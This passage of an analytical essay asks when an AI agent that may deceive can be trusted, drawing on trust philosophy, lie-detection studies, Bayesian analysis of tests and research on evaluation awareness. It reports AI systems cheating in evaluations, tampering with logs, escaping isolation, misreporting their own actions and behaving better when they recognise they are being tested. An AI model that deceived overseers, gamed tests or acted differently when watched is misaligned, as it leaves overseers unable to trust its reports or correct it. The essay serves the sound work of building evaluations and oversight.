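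Baier proposes a moral test for trust, which is whether the qualities each party relies on in the other would survive if the other knew about that reliance. Professional pride usually would, but ignorance and gullibility would not. She intended the test for relationships between people, but it also shows which arrangements with an AI system are fragile. If a company's audits work only while the agent fails to recognise them, the company is relying on the agent's ignorance. A policy of random audits is sturdier because the agent can know about it without knowing which sessions the company will check.

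### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that trust in an AI system is possible and still deny that it is ever reasonable. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust is warranted only when there is good evidence of honesty.
2. A capable deceiver can produce any evidence of honesty that an honest system would produce.
3. Therefore, trust in a capable AI system is never warranted.

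Some philosophers deny that trust requires evidence. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that we are entitled to trust someone by default when a norm requires them to do what we are trusting them to do, provided we have no reason for doubt. This fits everyday life fairly well, since a traveller who asks a stranger for directions does not first investigate the stranger's honesty. But researchers have documented deception by several current models, so the company has reasons for doubt and needs evidence.

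How much evidence trust needs is a separate question. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that they do not need it where they have proof. A sceptic who takes "good evidence" to mean evidence that rules out deception is therefore asking for something that would make trust unnecessary. If weaker evidence would do, the possibility of deception is not enough to establish the sceptic's conclusion.

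Evidence of honesty can also be useful even if a deceiver could produce any of it. Border officers learn something from a passport, even though passports can be forged, because most people who present one have not forged it. Similarly, because what a deceiver would probably do matters more than what it could do in principle, good behaviour is evidence of honesty to the extent that an honest system is more likely to show it than a dishonest one.

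Some of the evidence also comes from outside the system. Instead of asking the agent whether the tests ran, the company can look at records on a server that the agent cannot alter. The sceptic will reply that a sufficiently capable agent could get into the server, and the OpenAI agents did escape their intended isolation. But METR found only crude attempts at log tampering, which suggests that those agents could not produce whatever evidence they liked.

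So the premise is not true of every system that can deceive, but it becomes closer to true as systems become more capable. It is most worrying where one successful deception would be catastrophic, because a capable system with that aim would have every reason to behave well beforehand. It is hard to avoid the conclusion that good behaviour alone should not persuade anyone to trust a highly capable system with the last protection against a catastrophe, though the sceptic goes too far in saying "never".

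Even if a sceptical argument about trusting AI succeeded, there could still be reason to use it. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a climber who distrusts her partner but takes the partner's hand because there is nothing else to hold. A company with better options than the climber's could still use an AI agent it distrusts for work in which a false report would do little harm.

Another objection is that the argument seems to rule out trusting people too. A skilled embezzler can produce any evidence that an honest bookkeeper would, and O'Neill concedes that embezzlers and forgers often get away with it. Yet most employers who hire bookkeepers are not foolish to do so. If trust in people is sometimes warranted, the sceptic has to explain what makes AI different.

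### What supports trust between people

An employer can judge a bookkeeper by more than past conduct. Both usually have an interest in the firm's survival, and a bookkeeper who wants to keep the job has the kind of interest Hardin described. Nobody knows whether a language model values its relationship with a customer, and it often keeps no memory of a session. Training may give it aims that usually coincide with the customer's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score, which served OpenAI's purposes only while they earned it by solving the exercises. Hardin's account fits the developer better than the model, because the developer wants customers to come back. Even between people, the wish to continue a relationship offers little protection when one of them could gain more from deception than from the relationship.

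A reputation is both evidence about past conduct and an incentive to behave well. An AI system's record can be very large because many customers use the same model at once, but it is evidence about only one version. Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated scenarios, so anyone who had judged the newer model by the older one's reputation would have trusted it far too little. A future version might instead behave worse than its predecessor's reputation suggests.

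Reputation is an incentive only for someone who would lose something by damaging it. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. A developer could do something similar by accepting liability for its agent's false reports. As far as anyone knows, the agent itself has nothing comparable to offer. Even a sincere developer can claim too much about its model, as Anthropic did in its first explanation of its models' attacks.

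Sanctions raise a similar problem. A bookkeeper who steals may go to prison. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that deceives, but that prospect deters the model only if it has aims that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate and it expects to be caught. Baier is wary of sanctions even between people. She describes a husband who concludes that only fear of penalties keeps his wife to her duties. His trust, she writes, has then deteriorated into reliance on a threat, and a sensible husband would leave his wife almost no discretion, since she could use it to change the balance of power. A company that reached the same conclusion about its AI agent would have reason to approve every action itself, and would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

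Employers also understand bookkeepers because both are people. Employers know roughly what greed and shame feel like, and what sort of temptation makes an honest person steal. That knowledge helps little with a model that often writes that an action would harm a real person and then carries it out. People reason in self-serving ways too, but we have long experience of how they do it. Unlike an employer with a bookkeeper, though, researchers can return a model to the same point in a task, change one piece of evidence and run it again.

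Finally, an employer can ask a second person to check the books. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 5% chance of going along with a fraud. If their decisions are independent, all three will do so in about one case in 8,000. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, that rises to one case in 20. O'Neill likewise says that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds no credibility. METR took a similar risk at OpenAI when it had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse an attack that the model had taken part in.

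Copies of a model do not always act alike. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only a minority of its runs in the AISI exercises, and a copy told to review work may behave differently from the copy that did it. Similarity between copies can even help, because a fault that testers find in one gives the developer reason to withdraw them all, whereas catching one dishonest bookkeeper reveals little about other bookkeepers. But a company that wants a second opinion on its agent's work still has reason to get it from a person or another developer's model, and to check whether that model tends to make the same mistakes.

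## How people gain and lose trust in a system that may deceive them

Anyone who reviews an AI agent's work has to decide how far to believe each report. Researchers have studied similar decisions for decades in people who supervise autopilots and factory controllers, and psychologists have studied how people deal with human liars. People generally adjust their trust sensibly when they soon find out whether they were right to believe something, but they do much worse when they never find out, as is usually the case when a deception succeeds.

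### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Unlike Baier's, their definition does not require good will. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, so one can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it.

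Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's abilities and leads people to misuse it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's abilities and leads people not to use it, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Under-trust can also be dangerous. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes drivers who keep control of a car even though the automation would drive it more safely.

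Researchers measure trust as an attitude with questionnaires, often on a seven-point scale, and reliance by watching what people do. To distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, an experimenter has to know which of the system's outputs were wrong. The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the rate of under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Anthropic's hired testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, which measures over-reliance but not how often they would have refused safe commands.

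Trust that matches a system's average reliability can still be misplaced in particular cases. Suppose 95% of an agent's reports are true, and an engineer accepts 95% of them at random. Her overall reliance matches the agent's reliability, yet she accepts 95% of the false reports. Lee and See therefore also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it follows the system's performance on particular functions and at particular moments. Specificity matters a great deal with a system that might deceive, because such a system could be truthful about nearly everything and lie only where lying would benefit it.

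Choosing suspicious people as reviewers may not help. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that can support trust: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. They note that trust based on performance alone tends to be more fragile than trust also based on an understanding of motives. Users of a language model must rely mostly on performance, because researchers understand its inner workings poorly and training may have given it aims its designers didn't intend. But users can judge its performance only if they can tell its true reports from its false ones.

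### Detecting lies without help

People are poor at telling truth from lies when they have only the speaker to judge by. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to spot lies in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

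Studies of this kind usually present equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the implications of this practice. Lies are much rarer in ordinary work, so an accusation is less likely to be correct. If ten of an agent's 1,000 statements were lies, a judge with the average rates would catch about five of them and wrongly suspect 386 of the 990 true statements. Only about one accusation in 83 would be correct. A real reviewer who expected few lies would probably make fewer accusations, but would then miss more lies.

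Experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, analysed 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people. Bond and DePaulo looked for individuals who were exceptionally good at it, but according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best score, about 75%, was no higher than the top score to be expected if that many people had guessed. A company therefore gains little by asking an experienced investigator to look for signs of lying in its AI agent's reports.

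These studies concern human liars, whose voices provide some clues that they are lying. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear the liar than when they can only see the liar. An AI agent usually communicates in writing, so people don't have those clues. It can also argue for its account of events, and there is now good evidence that AI systems argue more persuasively than people do.

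*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

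The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had almost no sense of which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was nearly uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' impression that the other party had lied or made things up.

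The AI systems were arguing for positions that the researchers had assigned, not hiding misconduct, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The participants had no particular reason to check what they read. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a system would need to persuade a reviewer only long enough to get a dangerous change approved. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade its auditors, and their results give a reviewer good reason not to settle a doubt about a system by discussing it with that system.

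### After a lie comes to light

When people discover a deception, they have to decide whether to trust the deceiver again. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied this decision in *Promises and Lies* (2006) with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money grew to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictitious and returned nothing in the first two rounds, then $9 in each of the other five.

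For some participants, the partner had also lied. Before the first round it promised to return $12, and before the second it wrote that it would "really return $12 this time". The lies raised the share of participants who passed the money in round two by 35 percentage points. When the partner began to behave well, participants who had seen only selfish behaviour came to trust it again, but those who had also received lies recovered less trust. By round six, the observed gap between the groups in the likelihood of passing the money was 36 points. The researchers' model put the long-run gap at 37 points, but that estimate is extrapolated from a short game and has a wide margin of error.

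Promises and apologies did little to restore trust after lies. When there had been no lies, a promise to return $9 every time raised passing in round three by 58 points, though the promise made no difference after several rounds of good behaviour. After lies, the same promise raised passing in round three by only about seven points. An apology alone had no significant effect, with or without earlier lies.

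If lies do more lasting damage to trust than other bad behaviour, a deceiver has a reason to disguise a lie as something else. Suppose an AI agent falsely reports that it ran a safety check and, when an engineer finds out, writes only that it is sorry. If she thinks the false report was a malfunction, she may trust the agent again sooner than if it had admitted to misleading her. The apology would then restore trust by leaving her with a second false belief. A developer that judged its agent's apologies by how much trust they restored would be rewarding the agent for hiding its deception.

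Most research on trust in robots concerns mistakes rather than lies, and its results depend on how trust is measured. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that, in their earlier experiments, a single mistake could greatly reduce trust. People may still keep using the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), willingness to try again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

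Sources disagree somewhat about how well a robot can repair trust with words. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations, apologies and promises work best and can partly restore trust. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy returned trust to its original level after repeated violations. Esterwood also combined the results of many studies, and the University of Michigan School of Information's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* quotes him as saying that the overall effect is real but "not practically meaningful". This limited effect may be a good thing, because a language model can produce an apology or a promise whether or not its behaviour will change, which gives people reason to discount both.

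Deception can increase one kind of trust while reducing another. *Prosocial Lies* reports four studies in which lies told for the other person's benefit made people more willing to pass money to the liar. This was trust in the liar's benevolence. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, point out that the same research found that such lies damaged trust in the liar's integrity. A chatbot that flatters its users might similarly gain a reputation for kindness while becoming less believable. A company that relies on an agent's reports needs the agent to be honest, but a survey asking whether staff "trust" the agent could easily measure trust in its benevolence instead.

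Sarkadi and colleagues studied whether people would accept machines that deceive as part of a job. They recruited 810 Americans online and kept the 424 who passed attention checks. Each read five stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer and two spokespeople who misled someone on another's behalf. The deceiver was a person in some versions and an AI system in others. On a ten-point scale, trust in the human and AI deceivers differed by only 0.01 points, and judgements of moral acceptability differed by 0.02. Whether the deception helped the participant or was aimed at them also made no significant difference. But the stories were hypothetical, and many people expect a marketing expert to mislead a little, so the results may not apply to an engineer whose own agent has lied about a safety check.

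More direct evidence comes from a survey of 220 ChatGPT users who said it had given them deceptive answers (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*). Afterwards, 54.1% carried on as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% decided to stop. The researchers counted oversimplified and outdated answers as deceptive, so many of these cases were errors rather than deception in a stricter sense. They also recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months, which excluded anyone who had quit before then.

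People can reasonably keep using a system after it gives a false answer if they become more careful. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 users, and eight cut back on the kind of task where ChatGPT had misled them, which suggests that their trust was fairly specific to the task. Most decided whether to check an answer by how much was at stake. Checking was hardest on subjects they did not know, where they needed it most. A solicitor who checked almost every answer admitted that he would take an unfamiliar one "as the truth". Everyone in the study was reacting to falsehoods they had noticed, and no survey of users can show how people respond to the ones they missed.

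### Feedback, warnings and practice

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty because they know which answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people received advice from language models of varying reliability. When participants learned the correct answers, they adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice. But they did not easily ignore bad advice. Reliance fell to about chance level only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and whose feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful.

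The experiments found no significant calibration of trust when participants received no feedback. In the final rounds, models still changed participants' minds 89% of the time when their initial confidence was low and 44% of the time when it was high. Participants were warier of human advisers, and helpful humans changed fewer minds than language models whose help was mixed.

Practice alone seems to do little to help people tell good advice from bad. It may even make them less careful, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

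There is less evidence on warnings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But such a label is a weak warning, because it identifies the source without suggesting that the content is false. A stronger warning, such as "this agent sometimes lies about its tests", might make an engineer more suspicious of every report. Unless it also helped her pick out the false ones, she would accept fewer lies but also reject more true reports.

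### Frequent, visible errors and rare, hidden ones

Feedback works when errors are common and come to light soon. The number of falsehoods from which a user can learn is

discovered falsehoods = reports read × share that are false × share of false reports discovered.

Suppose a hypothetical engineer reads 1,000 reports a year. If one report in 20 is false and she discovers half of the false ones, she has 25 to learn from each year and will soon know what to check. If one in 100,000 is false and she discovers a tenth of those, she can expect to find one every 1,000 years.

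The engineer will also count every undiscovered lie as a true report, so her experience will lead her to trust the agent more than it deserves. If 5% of its reports are false and she discovers a fifth of those, the agent will seem to be 99% reliable. An agent that gets better at hiding its lies can also seem to have become more honest. If she discovers half as many lies after an update, the agent may be lying half as often, or it may be lying as often as before and hiding it better, and she can't tell which from her record.

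People may also learn too late that a system is deceiving them. Someone who touches a hot pan learns from a minor burn, but people might see no sign of a catastrophic deception until the catastrophe happens.

Under-trust can also be hard to unlearn, because people who stop using a system no longer see how it behaves. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, participants who kept their money still learned what their partner would have returned, which gave them a reason to trust the partner again. A company that stops using an agent after a false report gets no such information, so it won't learn from its own experience if the agent has improved.

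### Whether institutions can learn what individuals cannot

People can learn from each other's experience. An engineer who reads 1,000 of an agent's reports a year might discover a false one only once every 1,000 years. If 10,000 such engineers pooled their records, they would discover about ten of the roughly 100 false reports they received each year. An institution could investigate each discovery and warn everybody else.

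People already depend on institutions in this way. Lee and See point out that we trust engineers mainly because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because we have assessed each engineer's ability. Someone who crosses a bridge doesn't need to have learned from past collapses, provided that the people who license engineers have. Users of AI could similarly rely on an institution that had studied many more cases than they had.

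Institutions can also find patterns that no single user would see. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive saw one suspicious contribution and some unusually insistent strangers. AISI's researchers could rerun the situation many times, compare the results and show that the model's bad arguments all favoured carrying on.

The reply therefore holds for errors that are rare but visible. It is weaker for hidden ones, because pooling reports does not increase the share of lies that anyone discovers. If none of the 10,000 engineers can detect a certain kind of lie, their pooled record will contain ten million apparently true reports, and everyone will be more confident than a single engineer would have been. To do better, the institution has to discover a larger share of the lies, for instance by comparing a sample of reports with records the agent could not alter.

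Pooled records also take time to build up, and developers replace their models every few months. A lie that occurs once in ten million reports might appear only once in a year of the pooled record, and by then most of the engineers could be using another version. The institution's own staff are no better than other people at spotting lies by intuition, and a persuasive model could mislead an investigator as easily as an engineer.

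An institution meant to prevent the first catastrophic deception cannot wait for enough cases to count. It has to learn from failed attempts, such as the one on the maintainer. It can learn a good deal from these about systems that deceive clumsily or often, but less about a system that would try only once, and only when it was likely to succeed.

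## Whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of honesty

An institution that cannot wait for a catastrophic deception to learn whether a model is honest can try to provoke smaller ones. Testers put the model in a simulated workplace, give it something to gain by misleading someone, and record what it does. If the software company's agent behaves well in such a test, it may be honest, or it may be deceptive and have recognised that it was being tested.

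### What a passed test is worth

In this example, a system is deceptive if it would mislead its users about something important whenever it expected to get away with it. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of being deceptive before the test, and that honest systems pass 99% of the time, failing only when they make a mistake that looks like dishonesty. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be deceptive and 900 honest, and 891 of the honest ones would pass. If deceptive systems pass 95% of the time, 95 of them would pass too. The chance that a system which passes is deceptive would then be 95 out of 986, or about 9.6%, so passing would be almost no evidence of honesty. If deceptive systems pass only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 20 out of 911, or about 2.2%.

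This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in:

P(deceptive, given a pass) = P(deceptive) × P(pass, given deceptive) ÷ P(pass).

Here P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, counting honest and deceptive systems together. It is 98.6% in the first case and 91.1% in the second.

Nobody has measured the 10% starting estimate, and people can reasonably disagree about it. They can still agree on how much a pass should change their estimates, because it multiplies the odds that the system is deceptive by the same factor whatever estimate they start with. That factor is the pass rate of deceptive systems divided by the pass rate of honest ones. In the first case it is 0.96, which changes any estimate very little. In the second it is 0.20, which would lower an estimate of 50% to about 17%.

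| Deceptive systems that pass | Chance of deception after a pass | Chance of deception after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 82% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 90% |

In every row of the table, failing a test changes the estimate more than passing does. Järviniemi and colleagues accordingly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They concede that such behaviour is harder to interpret, since the model might not have treated real people the same way. If honest systems also misbehave when they think nobody real is involved, they fail more than 1% of the time, and a failure is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

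### Why repeating the test adds little

Running a weak test 100 times will probably add little evidence of honesty, because whatever gives the test away the first time, such as an oddly convenient temptation, is likely to give it away every time. If a deceptive system had an independent 95% chance of passing each time, 100 passes would lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.2%. But if 95% of deceptive systems recognise this kind of test and always pass it, while the other 5% always fail, the first pass rules out the 5% and the next 99 provide no further evidence.

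A long run of passes could even make deception look more likely. An honest system that accidentally fails 1% of tests has only a 37% chance of passing 100, so on these assumptions a perfect record would raise the chance of deception to 22%. Deceptive systems presumably fail some tests by accident too, and doing well is not in itself a reason to distrust a system. Still, the number of passes matters much less than whether a deceptive system would have failed any of the tests. Varied tests are better evidence than repeated ones, provided they don't all share a feature that reveals they are tests.

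### How often models recognise tests

Suppose a deceptive system passes every test it recognises as a test and 20% of the rest. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, its overall pass rate is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which is 20% if it recognises none, 60% if it recognises half and 95% if it recognises about 94%. Nobody knows *r* for a system with hidden aims, but researchers have measured how often current models show signs of recognising tests.

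The highest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or changing its behaviour. Other models are more definite. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

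Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, instead measures how often the model internally treated an automated audit as a test and this shaped a concrete choice it made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. The figure is the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, which was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more tests than its figure suggests, because a transcript in which the model's awareness affected nothing scores 5 or less.

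The definition and figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026). In it, cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence of awareness unclear and, more seriously, that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. The second objection seems right, because knowing that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits doesn't tell a reader how many of those audits the model would otherwise have failed, and the value of a pass depends on that number. Anthropic has reason to want the answer too, since it asks Claude, in its published constitution, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

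An average can also hide how much more often a model suspects a test in some scenarios than in others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses an earlier model that privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical conduct, where developers most need reliable results.

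Models from developers other than Anthropic also notice when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore-based safety laboratory, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the field, reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR in its chain of thought and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Such percentages come from different tests and definitions, so they do not show which developer's models are the most aware.

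Training by reward seems to encourage models to think about graders and oversight, without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined versions of the company's o3 model from a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable and included no alignment tasks. They report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the model's stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. This awareness stayed at zero in tests of ability. But the model increasingly reasoned about graders and oversight in both kinds of test, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Attention to the grader helps a model earn reward on many tasks, so it is unsurprising that training strengthens it.

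A model may also stop mentioning that it is being tested while still recognising the test. In one test, o3 had to decide whether to falsify a log. Between the end of its capability training and its release, reasoning about oversight in this test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention the grader. At least one Mythos model has recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Researchers discovered this only by examining the model's internal activity.

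### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and do what it would have done anyway, just as a driver who always keeps to the speed limit can notice a speed camera without slowing down. There is some evidence that many models do this.

The best evidence comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study that compared agents' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the correct objective moved results in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use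 was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

Tests can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. But the same experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it thinks the testers want. If future models guess this correctly more often, tests could start to make them look safer than they are. Telling a model about an evaluation may also change little because the model already suspects one.

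Some experiments have found that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Apollo Research found that covert harmful behaviour became more common when evaluation awareness was removed and rarer when it was added, according to a summary of a talk by its chief executive (Hobbhahn 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). Awareness can also worsen behaviour, since a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may comply more readily with a harmful request. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to find the internal activity associated with test awareness in openly available models and then strengthen or weaken it. A summary of the same research, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed from model to model.

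*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut far less often when told it was being tested. In a honeypot that made the shortcut available, the model took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, who ran the experiment in a couple of days.

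Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on the rest of the author's benchmark. It cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, and hardly at all in most environments. In the remaining cases, the author found on closer reading that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, having at first thought that the graders had wrongly accused it. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not a honeypot. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 and is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps. If that is right, a buyer who compared the two models by their honeypot scores would have mistaken better recognition of traps for greater honesty.

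Searching a model's reasoning for phrases such as "this is a test" will not reliably identify which results were affected by the model recognising a test. Across 32,000 runs with six models, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than the models' expressed awareness of being tested. Those results are correlational, but they are consistent with OpenAI's worry that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

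### Cheating, and asking a model about it

Models also misbehave in exercises that are plainly tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of data by hacking a simulated system, within stated rules. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by an unintended route. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets and probed the testing software for the answer. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

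AISI does not infer deceptive intent from the cheating it found. A model that looks up an answer has broken a rule, but it has not necessarily tried to make anyone believe something false. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than others, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability. For someone worried about evaluation awareness, the result is mildly reassuring, because a system trying to appear trustworthy would have little reason to break rules where AISI was likely to catch it. But AISI used another language model to find the attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds, so the number of subtler attempts that went unnoticed is unknown.

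AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some said their actions were allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules. The models' chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating, but sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

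Asking a model about its conduct is itself a test, so Bayes' rule applies to the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent cheats in 20% of its tasks, admits it half the time when asked, and never confesses to something it did not do. A denial would then be weak evidence, lowering the chance that the agent had cheated only from 20% to about 11%. Asking would still be worthwhile, because an admission would prove that the agent had cheated.

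A model can describe its own behaviour wrongly without planning to conceal anything. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's answers did not match its attacks because its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model's answers could be sincere, in whatever sense that word applies to a model, but still be a poor guide to its conduct. Interviewing an agent about its honesty therefore mainly shows a company how the agent answers questions.

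### Realistic tests and records from real use

One remedy is to build tests that models cannot recognise. Igor Ivanov reports that he made his tests for scheming, called LURE, indistinguishable from records of real use. He does not mind if models suspect that every interaction is a test, as long as they cannot tell when they are right. A deceptive system would then have to behave well all the time or risk exposure.

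However, constant suspicion of being tested makes a model more dangerous if it behaves worse when it thinks nobody real is involved. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that a real maintainer was part of an exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models state that they are in a simulation even during real use.

Tests are also hardest to make realistic when deception could do the most harm. A tester can copy an ordinary programming task from a company's files, but cannot safely give a model real control of a power grid. A deceptive system could therefore behave well in tests and wait for an opportunity that no tester would risk giving it.

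Records from real use avoid the problem of staging, and models seem to think about graders less often in real use than in tests. In samples of its own traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in roughly 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures cover only reasoning the models wrote down, but they suggest that ordinary records mostly show how a model behaves when it is not thinking about a test. However, ordinary use seldom gives a model the chance to do enormous harm.

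OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as a question of external validity, or how far test results carry over to real use. OpenAI uses fixed tests for known risks and supplements them with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits by adversarial testers. It acknowledges that each method has gaps. Using several is sensible because a system that recognises a fixed test may not recognise a simulated deployment, though a very capable one might recognise both.

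### Comparing watched and unwatched behaviour

Testers can also measure inconsistency directly by running the same task with and without signs of observation. An honest system should behave much the same in both versions. A large difference, like the fall from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2's cheating, shows that good behaviour in the watched version is weak evidence of good behaviour in the unwatched one. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use for this reason.

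The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because a deceptive system that realises the "unwatched" version is also a test will behave well in both and look consistent. Testers can get round this by weakening the model's internal sense of being tested, so that they no longer have to fool it with a convincing setting. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access to a model's internals, since a deceptive system that is aware of tests could appear harmless until release.

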